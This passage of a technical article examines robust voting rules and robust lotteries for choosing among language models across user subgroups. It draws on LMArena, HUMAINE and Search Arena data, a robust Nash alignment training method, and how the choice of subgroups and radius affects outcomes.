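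McCune and Wilson consider the paradox most serious when the division follows a natural line, such as geography. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, Nick Resnick would have won if only the two northernmost precincts of his district had been counted, and also if only the other fourteen had been, but he lost the election. Natural divisions that produced the paradox were much rarer than arbitrary ones. An organiser of robust lotteries should therefore worry less about whether any division at all changes the result than about whether an obvious one does, as when a lottery is computed for each region and then for the whole country.

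### Voting rules for yes-or-no decisions

*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) studies which rule a group should adopt for yes-or-no votes on a series of proposals when no one yet knows what the proposals will be or how members will feel about them. It measures a member's *responsiveness*, the probability that the outcome matches her preference.

A voting rule must, at minimum, give at least one member a responsiveness above one half. Otherwise, everyone would do at least as well under the inverse rule, which always makes the opposite decision. If the group is unsure how preferences will be distributed, the rule must meet this requirement under every distribution in a plausible set.

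Nakada and colleagues prove that a rule passes exactly when the members can be given fixed non-negative weights that make their weighted average responsiveness exceed one half under every distribution in the set. If every distribution is plausible, the rules that pass are the weighted majority rules that never produce a tie. Under such a rule, the members who get their way always hold more than half the weight, so the weighted average responsiveness exceeds one half, and at least one member's responsiveness must too.

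If all members count equally and their number is odd, only simple majority rule passes. A two-thirds rule with nine members fails because a proposal with five members in favour and four against is rejected, so only four get their way. If every vote divides like this and all members are equally likely to be among the four, everyone has a responsiveness of 4/9. The two-thirds rule can pass if the plausible set excludes such cases. For instance, it passes if five-to-four votes in favour make up less than 90 percent of the total and all other votes are unanimous.

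With an even number of members, no rule that treats them equally passes, because every vote might be an even split in which each member is equally likely to be on either side. In that case, everyone's responsiveness is exactly one half, however the rule breaks ties. A rule that gives one member a casting vote can pass, but it gives her slightly more weight than the others. The United States Senate uses a casting vote. The British House of Commons keeps the status quo after a tie, which treats members equally but meets only the weaker requirement that at least one member's responsiveness is no lower than one half.

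Averaging distributions can also make a rule fail. Suppose a three-member council requires unanimity and each proposal draws exactly one objection. If the same member always objects, she gets her way every time and the rule passes. If each member is equally likely to object, each gets her way only a third of the time, a responsiveness of one third, and the rule fails. The rule therefore passes under each of the three distributions with a fixed objector but fails under their average, which is why Nakada and colleagues require the plausible set to include all such averages.

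This requirement gives voters much less protection than a robust lottery does. A dictatorship satisfies it, since the dictator always gets her way. Simple majority rule also satisfies it in a town where 800 English speakers outvote 200 Spanish speakers on every issue. The theorem counters the objection that majority voting might serve nobody, but a minority could still lose every vote.

The members also have to judge the rule by the same set of distributions. Nakada and colleagues describe a group in which supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two thirds of voters agree with them. Both sides would welcome a two-thirds rule, but they cannot both be right. If the requirement had to hold however the members' beliefs differed, only a dictatorship would satisfy it.

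## What protection gains and costs in measured data

In the EN/ES example, hedging helps Spanish speakers and hurts English speakers, but the margins were invented. Khalaf and colleagues measured the same trade-off on four collections of comparisons between real language models. A study from October 2026 measured the trade-off for a training method that guards against changes in both preferences and the population.

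### Four languages on LMArena

The LMArena data contain about 136,000 votes on 53 models, cast between 17 April and 25 July 2025. To have enough votes on each pair, Khalaf and colleagues kept only 23 models and the four most common prompt languages, which left 37,109 votes. They also added one imaginary vote to each side of every contest, a standard way to prevent win rates of 0 or 100 percent when there are only a few votes. Prompt language is the only information in the data about who the voters are, so the subgroups are sets of prompts, and a vote by a Polish speaker who writes in English is counted in the English subgroup.

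When the votes are pooled, the maximal lottery picks Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. The fully robust lottery, as described earlier, mixes it with DeepSeek R1, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and a little Opus 4. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the figures test the method and are no guide to which model to use. An earlier version of the paper by Khalaf and colleagues gives the win rate of each choice against its strongest opponent in each language:

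| Language | Share of votes | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | Fully robust lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.5% | 48.7% | 45.2% |
| Polish | 13.0% | 47.8% | 43.9% |
| Russian | 9.5% | 28.6% | 43.9% |
| Chinese | 6.9% | 33.3% | 43.9% |

Gemini loses at least one contest in every language but none in the pooled data, because its strongest rivals differ by language. For example, OpenAI's o4 Mini beats it in English but loses to it in the other three languages.

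Hedging raises the guarantee of the worst-served language by 15 points and narrows the gap between the best- and worst-served from 20 points to just over one. It does so by lowering the guarantees of English and Polish voters. Polish voters are also a minority, but their guarantee under Gemini was already well above the level the lottery can offer everyone.

The overall loss from using the robust lottery instead of Gemini depends on which opponent voters compare it with. If each voter compares the draw with the strongest opponent in her own language, then out of 1,000 total votes the robust lottery loses about 30 wins among English and Polish voters and gains about 22 among Russian and Chinese voters, a net loss of 0.8 percentage points. If all voters face the same opponent, Gemini guarantees 50 percent, while the robust lottery guarantees at least 44.9 percent, the average of its guarantees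 in the four languages weighted by votes. The loss at the assumed population is therefore at most about five points.

Separate lotteries would guarantee 50 percent in every language, six points more than the common lottery guarantees in three of them. They would also look very different from one another:

- English voters would get Gemini three quarters of the time and o4 Mini for most of the rest.
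- Polish voters would always get o3, another OpenAI model.
- Chinese voters would get a mixture of five models, led by Gemini with 45 percent.
- Russian voters would get a mixture of seven, led by DeepSeek R1 with 31 percent, with Gemini below 3 percent.

The robust lottery leaves out o3, although o3 is the best choice in Polish and is included in the Russian and Chinese lotteries. As with model 3 in the EN/ES example, other models protect better against the worst losses.

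The gains in the small languages are much less certain than they look in the table. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so a pair has about 103 English votes on average but only 14 Russian and 10 Chinese. Gemini's win rate of 28.6 percent in Russian is two sevenths to the last published digit, which fits a count such as 4 wins in 14. With 14 votes, the standard error is about 12 points. Gemini's rate is also the lowest of 22 such results, and the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low. Gemini's true win rate in Russian is probably higher, so hedging probably helps less than it appears to.

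### Results on votes the method had not seen

To check for this kind of error, Khalaf and colleagues computed the lotteries from 80 percent of the votes and tested them on the other 20 percent, averaging over 200 resamples. As the radius grows from 0 to 1, the win rate rises in the worst-served language and falls modestly in the best-served one. All the test win rates are between roughly 30 and 45 percent, so even the pooled choice falls short of the promised 50 percent on new votes.

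For the population as a whole, the gap between training and test results shrinks from about 6 points at a radius of 0 to about 2 points at a radius of 1. At a radius of 0, the training guarantee is 50 percent by construction, so the test result is about 44 percent. The fully robust lottery guarantees at least 44.9 percent on the full data, and subtracting a gap of 2 points leaves about 43 percent. This comparison is rough and combines figures from two different runs, but it suggests that hedging lowers the result on new votes from the same population by about one point or less, instead of five.

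Khalaf and colleagues take the smaller gap as a sign that robust lotteries are more stable, but part of the improvement would appear even if hedging protected nobody. Suppose all 23 models were equally good in Chinese. A fifth of the Chinese votes is about two per pair of models. A single model faces 22 opponents and will almost certainly lose both votes to at least one of them, which gives it a measured win rate of 25 percent there once the imaginary votes are added. An equal lottery over four models averages over about eight votes against each outside opponent, so its lowest measured win rate is usually between 31 and 38 percent. Hedging would therefore appear to gain at least six percentage points.

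A lottery that spreads its probability is less exposed to chance in any one contest, whatever the reason for spreading it. A control, such as an equal lottery over the four models that do best in the pool, could separate the two effects. One could also choose the strongest opponent from the training votes and use the test votes only to measure the result against it.

The selected models also vary with the sample. In the resampled runs, the lottery concentrates on Gemini at a radius of 0 and shifts towards models such as o3 and Llama 4 Maverick as the radius grows. The chart of average probabilities includes o3, which has zero probability in the full data, and omits Opus 4, which has 6.7 percent. Khalaf and colleagues describe robust lotteries as recovering a stable set of top models. The evidence supports stability for Gemini and a few strong rivals, but not for the exact set.

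### What a budget changes

Without a limit on expected cost, the robust lottery costs more than Gemini alone, so the extra spending might explain its extra protection. Khalaf and colleagues also computed the best lotteries under such a limit, and the robust lottery has a substantially higher worst-language win rate than the pooled one across the range of budgets.

A short calculation shows otherwise. Drop Opus 4, which accounts for most of the cost, and scale up the other three models in proportion. The average price falls to about $0.65 per million input tokens, roughly half of Gemini's. Opus 4 had a probability of 6.65 percent, so it can have contributed at most 6.65 points to any win rate. The remaining models therefore guarantee at least

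(43.92 - 6.65) / 0.9335 = 39.9 percent

in every language, compared with 28.6 percent for Gemini. Most of the protection comes from adding DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, which cost less than 30 cents each. These prices cover only the text sent to a model, and a model that writes long answers can cost more in practice than its input price implies.

### Disagreement about direction and about size

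Languages may disagree about which of two models is better, and Khalaf and colleagues measure how often with a reversal rate. They define it as the chance that two subgroups, drawn in proportion to their votes, prefer different models. For the five most disputed pairs on LMArena it lies between 42 and 47 percent. At the top of the list are Gemini 2.0 Flash and the thinking version of Opus 4. English voters, who cast 63 percent of the votes on this pair, preferred Opus, while the other three languages preferred Gemini:

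2 × 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.47

The formula behind this figure lets both draws come from the same language, so the rate cannot exceed 50 percent. If they had to come from different languages, as the written definition requires, the rate for this pair would be about 85 percent. The languages are therefore about as divided on these pairs as the measure can show, although some majorities consist of only a few votes.

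A reversal rate measures only the direction of each preference, not its size. Two subgroups that split 51 to 49 in opposite directions count as a full reversal, yet either would lose almost nothing by accepting the other's choice. This matters in HUMAINE, a collection of 174,000 votes on 33 models that includes each voter's age, country, ethnicity and politics. Khalaf and colleagues analyzed 15 of the models, once by ethnic group and once by political affiliation. For political groups, several pairs reach the maximum reversal rate of 50 percent, but the groups' win rates are close together, so hedging can improve little.

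They repeated the analysis on Search Arena, which has about 24,000 votes from March to May 2025 on 13 models that search the web. There they grouped the votes by language and by what the voter wanted, such as looking up a fact or getting a recommendation. The approximate spread of win rates, over all subgroups and all radii, limits how much hedging could gain in each case:

| Data and subgroups | Votes used | Training votes | Test votes |
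|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE, ethnic group | 23,151 | 20 to 50% | 30 to 48% |
| HUMAINE, political affiliation | 13,158 | 38 to 50% | 38 to 46% |
| Search Arena, language | 17,240 | 30 to 50% | 34 to 44% |
| Search Arena, purpose | 12,989 | 33 to 50% | 30 to 45% |

The political groups (Democrats, Republicans, independents and Labour supporters) have the least to gain from hedging. Without it, the worst-served group still has a win rate of about 38 percent, and no result on the test votes is more than about eight points higher. Ethnic groups differ more on the training votes, where the lowest win rate is near 20 percent.

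In the ethnic data, the lowest win rate is about ten points higher on the test votes than on the training votes, though one would expect it to be lower. The imaginary votes probably explain the difference. Voters of mixed ethnicity cast 1,392 votes, or 13 per pair, and fewer than three of those 13 are in the test set. With so few real votes, adding one imaginary vote to each side turns a true win rate of 20 percent into about 33 percent. This biases test results for small subgroups towards 50 percent. The results can still help to compare two lotteries within the same subgroup, but they understate how badly a subgroup is served.

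When the Search Arena data are grouped by purpose, the same person can belong to several subgroups. She might look up a fact in the morning and want a restaurant recommendation in the evening. Uncertainty about the subgroups' weights is then uncertainty about what people will ask for, and a lottery that does well for every purpose protects each user if her own needs change.

In the Open LLM data, the subgroups are five standard tests rather than groups of voters. They include the general-knowledge test MMLU and the medical test MedMCQA. A model wins a comparison when it answers a question correctly and its opponent does not. Questions that both get right or both get wrong do not count, which can turn a small difference in accuracy into a large margin. If the first model alone gets 5 questions in 100 right and the second alone gets 3, their accuracies differ by two percentage points, but the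 first wins 62.5 percent of the comparisons that count. Khalaf and colleagues report that hedging again narrows the gap between training and test results. The weights here express how much each test should matter, so a census could not determine them. If one model is the most accurate on all five tests, it is a robust Condorcet winner and hedging does not change the result.

### When the preferences themselves may be wrong

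All these experiments treat each subgroup's preferences as known and vary only the weights. But the preferences are also estimates, and people change their minds. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) protect against both problems in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* by letting an adversary alter the pairwise preferences directly.

Their method extends Nash learning, which trains a language model to have the highest win rate against its strongest opponent. For each prompt there is a list of possible answers and an estimated probability, for every pair, that people prefer one to the other. The adversary chooses a rival policy and also new values for these probabilities. Changing a probability from q to p uses up

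p ln(p/q) + (1 - p) ln((1 - p)/(1 - q))

of a fixed budget, and the amounts for all the pairs must not add up to more than the budget. This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Turning a 52 percent preference into a tie costs 0.0008, while turning an 80 percent preference into a tie costs 0.22, nearly 300 times as much. The adversary can therefore overturn narrow majorities almost for free.

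This protects against more changes than allowing for a range of subgroup weights would. Changing the weights shifts the preferences on all pairs together, but only slightly on pairs where the subgroups agree. The adversary here can change each pair independently. That is appropriate if the estimates may be noisy or opinions may change. If only the subgroup sizes are uncertain, some of the protection is unnecessary because it covers preferences that no mix of the subgroups could produce.

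Ahmed and colleagues also keep the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. If τ sets the strength of the penalty, a policy's score against a rival is

win rate - τ × (policy's divergence from the starting model) + τ × (rival's divergence from it)

The aim is the policy with the highest score against the worst combination of rival and altered preferences.

### Why the exact problem is hard

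Once the policy and the altered preferences are fixed, the best rival is easy to find. The adversary takes the starting model's probabilities and raises those of the answers that do best against the policy. Once this rival is substituted into the score, the adversary has only the preferences left to choose, and this choice is harder. He wants to minimise the score, which is now a concave function of the preferences. If he has two good plans, each altering different comparisons in favour of a different rival, a compromise between them can be worse for him than either. A search that improves a plan in small steps can therefore stop at one that is far from the best. Minimising a concave function over a convex set is NP-hard in general, although Ahmed and colleagues do not prove that their problem is.

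The penalty makes the problem harder than finding a robust lottery. Without it, the strongest rival always puts all its probability on a single answer, so one could find the worst preferences for each answer in turn, which is a convex problem that standard software can solve. With the penalty, the rival spreads its probability over many answers, and this method no longer works. Training a language model realistically requires the penalty, because it keeps the model close to the fluent text it started from.

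### The four-player approximation

Instead of enforcing the budget strictly, Ahmed and colleagues charge the adversary a price for exceeding it. If γ is the price, the score becomes

original score + γ × (divergence used - budget)

The method now updates four quantities at the same time. It changes the policy and the penalty to raise the score, and the rival and the preferences to lower it. The penalty rises when the adversary exceeds his budget and falls when he stays under it. Each update uses both the current and the previous direction of improvement, which prevents the four quantities from cycling forever. The method returns the average over all rounds.

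In the exact problem, the price can depend on the rival, whereas the approximation fixes the price before the rival is chosen. Fixing the price first can only help the adversary, so the approximate score is never too optimistic, apart from a small error δ that comes from keeping every preference probability between δ and 1 - δ.

The price must also stay above a minimum of at least 1/(4τ). Bending the preferences is then expensive enough that a compromise between two plans is never worse for the adversary than the average of the two, and the simultaneous adjustments settle down. For a finite list of answers, Ahmed and colleagues prove that the resulting policy comes within

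budget × minimum price + δ

of the best possible worst-case score, plus an error that shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

The strength of this guarantee depends on the settings. With τ at 0.05, the minimum price is 5. A budget of 0.2 then gives a possible shortfall of 1, the full range of a win rate, so the guarantee rules out no outcome. Reducing the shortfall to five percentage points would require a budget of 0.01 or less. The shortfall term disappears if the best price lies within the permitted range for every policy and every rival, but this is hard to check in advance. A weak penalty also slows the method down. The bound on the number of rounds contains a factor of at least e^(1/τ), which is about 485 million when τ is 0.05.

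The guarantee covers the score with the penalty included, and only if people's real preferences lie within the budget. It does not cover free-form text, where nobody can list all the possible answers. Ahmed and colleagues state that none of their three experiments verifies the guarantee.

### Sixty games with one fragile majority

The first experiment used 60 artificial prompts with three answers each. The preferences form a cycle with one slim majority, between 51.5 and 54 percent, and two large ones, between 75 and 90 percent. Reversing the slim majority turns one answer into a Condorcet winner, as in the EN/ES example when EN passes one half.

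Ahmed and colleagues trained robust policies with budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and compared them with ordinary Nash learning, which trusts the estimated preferences. They solved the adversary's problem exactly, which is feasible with three answers, so the experiment tests the goal and not the four-player approximation. When the adversary's budget in the test matched the one used in training, the robust policy had a better worst-case score on all 60 prompts:

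| Budget in training and test | Average gain | Share of the attainable gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 points | 91% |
| 0.2 | 3.1 points | 96% |
| 0.4 | 4.9 points | 97% |

The robust policies also did better than ordinary Nash learning on every prompt when the adversary's budget was larger than the one they were trained for. When the budget was much smaller, they sometimes did worse. The policy trained for a budget of 0.4 did worse on all 60 prompts when the actual budget was 0.05, and on three quarters of them when it was 0.1. The policy trained for 0.2 did worse on average when the actual budget was 0.05.

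The gains are modest given that the researchers designed these games to reward hedging. By the formula above, a budget of only 0.14 is enough to turn a 75 percent majority into a tie. A budget of 0.2 can therefore reverse some of the solid majorities, which the researchers describe as safe from the adversary, and a budget of 0.4 can reverse most of them. Even against that much distortion, the best possible policy gains only about five points over ordinary Nash learning.

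### Film reviews and three constructed groups

In a second, larger experiment, Ahmed and colleagues took the opening sentences of 8,000 film reviews from IMDb and had a small language model write eight continuations of each. Scoring rules simulated three groups of people, who preferred detailed, concise or balanced writing. Each group had a third of the weight in the assumed population.

The researchers then altered the preferences in two ways. They changed the pairwise probabilities at random, and they shifted the weights of the three groups and scaled the resulting change to a set size. For each prompt they drew 600 altered sets of preferences and counted how often the robust policy had a win rate of at least 50 percent against the ordinary one. For policies trained with three different budgets, with the penalty strength τ at 0.01, the shares under shifted group weights were:

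| Budget in training | Small shift (0.05) | Medium shift (0.20) | Large shift (0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97.4% | 89.7% | 81.8% |
| 0.05 | 97.0% | 89.3% | 81.6% |
| 0.15 | 91.7% | 84.0% | 77.5% |

Random changes gave similar results, from 98.6 down to 76.6 percent. A small training budget did at least as well as a larger one, even when the preferences later moved much further than the budget allowed.

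These percentages measure how often a policy wins, not by how much. A policy that won 50.1 percent of comparisons under every altered set of preferences would score 100 percent.

The robust policy's advantage here is also greatest close to the estimated preferences and declines with distance, which is the reverse of what protection should produce. In the three-answer games, the robust policies could lose when the preferences stayed close to the estimate, and they won when the preferences moved further away. At the estimated preferences, ordinary Nash learning should already have found the policy that is hardest to beat, given the penalty. Another policy can do better there only if it has moved further from the starting model than the penalty made worthwhile, or if the ordinary training had not fully converged. Either would give the robust policy an advantage unrelated to uncertainty. The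 robust policy usually beat this baseline, including after the group weights shifted, but the experiment does not show that hedging was the reason.

### Summaries judged by outside models

In the third experiment, Ahmed and colleagues trained a Qwen language model with 1.5 billion parameters to summarise online posts. PairRM, a model that compares two texts directly instead of scoring each one, estimated the preferences. Its judgements on real summaries formed a cycle in only 1.4 percent of triples, which fits the earlier evidence that cycles are uncommon.

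Listing every possible summary is impossible, so the researchers used a sampled version of their method in which a second language model learns to play the rival. The budget applied to the average comparison. A budget of 0.01 lets an even comparison move to about 57 against 43, and a budget of 0.05 lets it move to about 66 against 34. Three other language models, which had played no part in the training, then judged 1,000 pairs of summaries. The robust model's share of wins over ordinary Nash learning was:

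| Budget in training | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Gemma 4 | Nemotron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |

The robust models won five of the six comparisons and statistically tied the sixth. With 1,000 pairs, chance in which posts were chosen cannot explain win rates of 58 percent or more. However, the six results come from only two robust models, so a lucky training run would affect three of them at once.

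The outside judges stand in for users whose tastes differ from those in the training data, but they may simply have recognised better summaries, which PairRM's own preferences would also have favoured. Besides using altered preferences, the robust model trained against a rival that learns, while the ordinary one trained against a mixture of itself and the starting model. A run with the learning rival and a budget of zero would show which change was responsible.

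### The price at the assumed population

Khalaf and colleagues find that hedging lowers performance even if the estimated population is right, at least on the votes used to compute the lottery. The three-answer games show the same effect. The experiments with film reviews and summaries show no such loss, and Ahmed and colleagues say that their method keeps comparable performance under the estimated preferences. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, make a stronger claim for a related method, which gives extra weight to a model's worst comparisons. They claim that it gives more consistent results across different parts of the data, with no statistically significant drop in the average win rate.

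The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. In a known population, the maximal lottery already has the highest possible guarantee, 50 percent, so hedging cannot improve on it. When two trained language models are compared, however, the robust one can beat the ordinary one, because training rarely reaches the best possible policy and a change made for robustness may also improve training. The choice of baseline also mattered in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments, where most of the apparent gain for minorities disappeared once the comparison used equal amounts of data. An organiser who reads that robustness did not reduce performance should therefore check whether the ordinary method was close to its optimum.

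If the LMArena figures are roughly right, most voters lose only three or four points under full protection across four languages, and a sixth gain ten to fifteen, though noise probably inflates the gains. Results from the three-answer games suggest that the larger mistake is to prepare for far more uncertainty than there is, since such a policy can do worse than one that ignores uncertainty.

Neither study tested a real change in the mix of users. Khalaf and colleagues plot each language's weekly share on LMArena, but their test votes come from the same fourteen weeks as their training votes. One could compute a lottery from the April and May votes and test it on the July votes. Ahmed and colleagues shifted the weights of their groups, but they used scoring rules in place of people, and language models in the summary experiment.

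Nobody has deployed either method in these studies. With a robust lottery, a user might get DeepSeek R1 for one question and Gemini for the next. LMArena votes compare two answers to the same prompt, so they cannot show whether people would mind a service whose style and abilities change between questions.

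## Who chooses the subgroups and the range of weights

Someone has to choose the subgroups and the radius that sets the range of weights before a robust lottery can be computed, because the mathematics does not determine either. Both choices can change which alternative wins. The choice of subgroups also limits who is covered by the guarantees. Khalaf and colleagues kept only the four most common prompt languages in their LMArena data, so the guarantees they measured do not cover German speakers.

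### Splitting a subgroup never raises the guarantee

Suppose an organiser splits subgroup k into two parts, the first containing a share s of k's members. The subgroup's margins are then a weighted average of the parts' margins, with weights s and 1 - s. If k had reference weight rₖ, the parts get reference weights srₖ and (1 - s)rₖ.

Take any weights w in the old plausible set, and divide wₖ between the parts in the same proportions. The pooled margins stay the same, and so does the distance from the reference weights:

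s|wₖ - rₖ| + (1 - s)|wₖ - rₖ| = |wₖ - rₖ|

Splitting a subgroup without changing the radius keeps every population in the set and can add populations in which one part of the subgroup has grown and the other has shrunk. Because adding populations cannot raise the best guarantee, splitting a subgroup cannot raise it.

In the town choosing between a library and a pool, 52.5 percent of residents support the library when the first language group makes up 45 percent of the town. With these preferences fixed, the result still depends on how the council divides the residents. If it treats the town as a single subgroup, it picks the library and guarantees a win rate of 50 percent. If it distinguishes the two language groups and allows any weights, the robust lottery gives the library a 60 percent chance and guarantees a win rate of 38 percent. If it treats every resident as a separate subgroup, the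 lottery is a coin toss that guarantees a win rate of 25 percent.

The effect also appears at a small radius. With two language groups and a radius of 0.04, the library still wins everywhere in the plausible set. With one subgroup per resident, the same radius allows pool supporters to replace library supporters who make up four percent of the town. Support for the library can then fall to 48.5 percent, and the best guarantee drops to 48.8 percent.

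Splitting a subgroup into parts with identical preferences does not change the outcome, because moving weight between those parts leaves every pooled margin the same. So a faction cannot gain influence by dividing itself in two, as it could if every subgroup had an equal share of the vote.

### One voter per subgroup

In the extreme case, every voter is a subgroup and every set of weights is plausible. If each voter ranks the alternatives without ties, and T alternatives are ranked first by at least one voter, then the only robust lottery gives each of these T alternatives a probability of 1/T. It guarantees a win rate of 1/(2T).

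To prove this, we only need to check populations of identical voters, since an average of margins cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Take a voter whose favourite is c, and a lottery that gives c probability p.

- Against c, the lottery ties if it draws c and loses otherwise, so its average margin is p - 1.
- Against any other opponent, the lottery wins if it draws c and at worst loses otherwise, so its average margin is at least p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1. This is never below p - 1.

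The voter's own favourite is therefore the strongest opponent, and the lottery's score is p - 1, where p is the smallest probability it gives to any of the T favourites. Those probabilities sum to at most 1, so p is at most 1/T, and it equals 1/T only when every favourite has probability 1/T. The best score is 1/T - 1, which is a win rate of 1/(2T).

The number of voters who share a favourite does not affect its probability of being chosen. If 999 residents want a library and one wants a statue, each option gets a probability of one half, whereas random dictatorship would give the statue a probability of one in a thousand.

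The rule also ignores compromises. Suppose the ten members of a committee have ten different favourites but the same second choice. The second choice beats each favourite by nine votes to one, so it is the Condorcet winner. The robust lottery never selects it, because if the whole population shared any one member's preferences, it would lose to that member's favourite. Each favourite gets a probability of one tenth, and the guaranteed win rate is 5 percent.

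This result needs both a large radius and tiny subgroups. With one subgroup per voter, a radius of 0.1 means that copies of other voters may replace up to a tenth of the electorate. The library would still win with almost 90 percent support.

### Who gains from a new subgroup

When every mix is plausible, the fully robust lottery for the EN/ES example is (2/3, 1/3, 0), so model 3 is never chosen. Suppose its developer persuades the organiser to add a third subgroup, people who summarise legal documents. In this subgroup, model 3 beats both rivals by 0.6, and model 1 beats model 2 by 0.6.

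If the lottery picks models 1 and 3 with probabilities A and C, its margin is -0.6(1 - A) against model 1 in EN and -0.6(1 - C) against model 3 in the new subgroup. Since A and C cannot both exceed one half, the best possible score is -0.3, and only the lottery (1/2, 0, 1/2) achieves it. Adding the subgroup therefore raises model 3's probability from zero to one half, lowers model 2's from one third to zero, and reduces the guaranteed win rate from 40 to 35 percent, regardless of the subgroup's size.

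Developers could easily find such subgroups. In the LMArena votes that Jung and colleagues analysed, none of Anthropic's eight Claude models ranked in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. The model minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 contests and lost 30. Luck cannot explain that record. People who process data or do mathematics may also have a good claim to be counted separately.

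But a developer who can propose a subgroup after seeing the votes could also pick one in which its model did well by chance. Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts into 400 fine clusters, which leaves each of the 53 models with about nine decisive votes per cluster on average. A model whose true win rate is 50% would win at least eight out of nine in about eight of the 400 clusters.

Someone may even be able to invent a subgroup. Voters on LMArena join a language subgroup by writing in that language, and the public data do not identify voters, so one person may cast many votes. The 116 languages that Moondra and colleagues list include the constructed languages Klingon and Volapük. They fitted a ranking to a language only if it had at least 50 votes, which one person could cast in a few evenings. At a radius of one, those 50 votes would have the same standing as 26,172 English ones.

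A higher minimum makes this harder but also excludes real small communities. Reducing the radius rho limits the damage without excluding anyone. A subgroup with almost no members can reach a weight of at most rho, so adding it lowers any lottery's guaranteed win rate by at most rho. But a small radius also gives genuine minorities little protection.

### Which divisions matter

An organiser can defend a division more easily if people on either side of it want different things. Petrova and colleagues tested three divisions on HUMAINE, a dataset they collected in the US and UK. A model's rank shifted by an average of 2.8 places for age, but only 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older participants and ranked first among them in both countries. Petrova and colleagues did not study gender, education or income.

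Khalaf and colleagues did not divide the same dataset by age, so they may have missed the division for which hedging matters most.

The two analyses also seem to differ on how much ethnicity matters. Petrova and colleagues found that it produced the smallest shifts in rank, but Khalaf and colleagues found that it produced a much wider spread of win rates than politics did. Their methods could explain the difference. Khalaf and colleagues estimated each subgroup's margins separately, so chance can make small ethnic groups look unusual. Petrova and colleagues pulled each subgroup's results towards the average, which reduces noise but can hide real disagreement, especially in small subgroups. Rank shifts are also an imperfect measure of what hedging could gain, since a model can drop several places among similarly rated models without losing many votes.

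How much the ranking of models appears to vary by task depends on how finely one divides the tasks. Moondra and colleagues used ten broad types of task and found that a ranking for one type predicted votes on that type hardly better than the overall ranking did. Jung and colleagues used 53 narrower categories. In home maintenance, the order of the models was almost the same as overall, with a rank correlation above 0.93 (1 would mean an identical order). The correlation was 0.70 in web frontend programming and 0.60 in data processing.

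Those categories were partly a matter of judgment. Jung and colleagues had a language model propose them, then added a tenth of the higher-level categories by hand and reassigned 13 percent of the clusters. When they repeated the procedure with different numbers of clusters, the results matched for 86 percent of prompts on whether the prompt's category was one where rankings diverge strongly.

Neither dataset can show whether age matters more than language, because LMArena records no ages and HUMAINE recruited in two mostly English-speaking countries. Within one dataset, an organiser can compare a proposed division with a random one that has subgroups of the same sizes. The random division will also lower the measured guarantee, because small subgroups are noisy, so a drop under the proposed division is evidence of real disagreement only if it is larger than the drop under the random one.

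### Setting the radius from the sample size

Khalaf and colleagues offer a rule for choosing the radius when the organiser estimates the weights from a sample of n records in K subgroups:

rho = √(K/n) + √((2/n) × ln(2/δ))

Here δ is the accepted probability that the true weights lie outside the plausible set. If the formula gives more than 1, the radius is 1.

The first term bounds the average error. A subgroup's estimated weight typically differs from its true weight by about √(w(1 - w)/n), and these errors add up to at most √(K/n) across all K subgroups. The second term allows for an unlucky sample. Replacing one record changes the total error by at most 2/n, so the total is unlikely to be far above its average.

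For LMArena, n is 37,109 and K is 4. With δ at 0.05, the two terms are 0.010 and 0.014, so the radius is about 0.024. A radius of 0.012 would be enough, because the proof bounds the sum of the absolute errors and the radius is half of that sum.

However, the rule treats each vote as an independent draw from the population. If each person cast ten votes, all in the same language, there would be only about 3,700 independent records, and applying the rule to that number would give a radius of 0.077.

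The rule's radius also grows with K, so finer subgroups widen the range of plausible mixes. If every record is its own subgroup, K equals n, the first term of the radius alone is 1, and every mix is plausible. An organiser who keeps splitting subgroups and applies the rule each time will eventually give the man with the statue as much influence as the 999 who want a library.

### How much populations really change

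A radius of 0.024 covers the error in estimating who voted on LMArena between April and July 2025. It does not cover uncertainty about who will use a chatbot next year or how LMArena voters differ from other users.

Figures for ChatGPT suggest how large such changes can be. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, and Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, report OpenAI's data on what people ask for. IT之家's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the company's figures on age. The Harvard Gazette (2025) describes a study that inferred users' gender from their first names. With two subgroups, the share of weight that moves is simply the change in either one's share:

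| Subgroup | Change in share | Weight moved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for work | 51.6% to 32.2% | 0.19 | Rijo |
| Requests for writing, since July 2024 | 34% to 21% | 0.13 | Rijo |
| Messages from people aged 35 and over, in one year | up 5 points | 0.05 | IT之家 |
| Weekly users with typically male names, early 2023 to July 2025 | about 80% to just under 50% | 0.30 | Harvard Gazette |

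These shifts are two to twelve times the radius given by the sample-size rule. In France and Czechia, the share of messages from people aged 35 and over rose by more than ten percentage points in a year. None of the figures concerns language, so they cannot be used to set the radius for the four LMArena languages, but they show that sampling error is a poor guide to how much the makeup of a user base can change.

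The difference between the voters and the eventual users can be just as large. Jung and colleagues report that about 30 percent of LMArena prompts concern programming, while Rijo puts coding help at 4.6 percent of ChatGPT requests. The definitions may not match exactly, but the gap is about 25 points. A company that serves the general public should correct its reference weights for a known gap like this and reserve the radius for changes it cannot predict.

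The same applies to steady trends. If older people's share has been rising for years, the best estimate for next year is higher than today's figure. A plausible set defined by a radius allows that share to fall by as much as it can rise. Separate ranges for each subgroup can extend further in the expected direction, and the problem remains a linear program.

The choice of radius affects developers too. On LMArena, a larger radius moves probability from Gemini 2.5 Pro to rivals such as DeepSeek R1, so Google would prefer a small radius and DeepSeek a large one. An organiser can avoid suspicion by announcing the subgroups and the radius before counting the votes.

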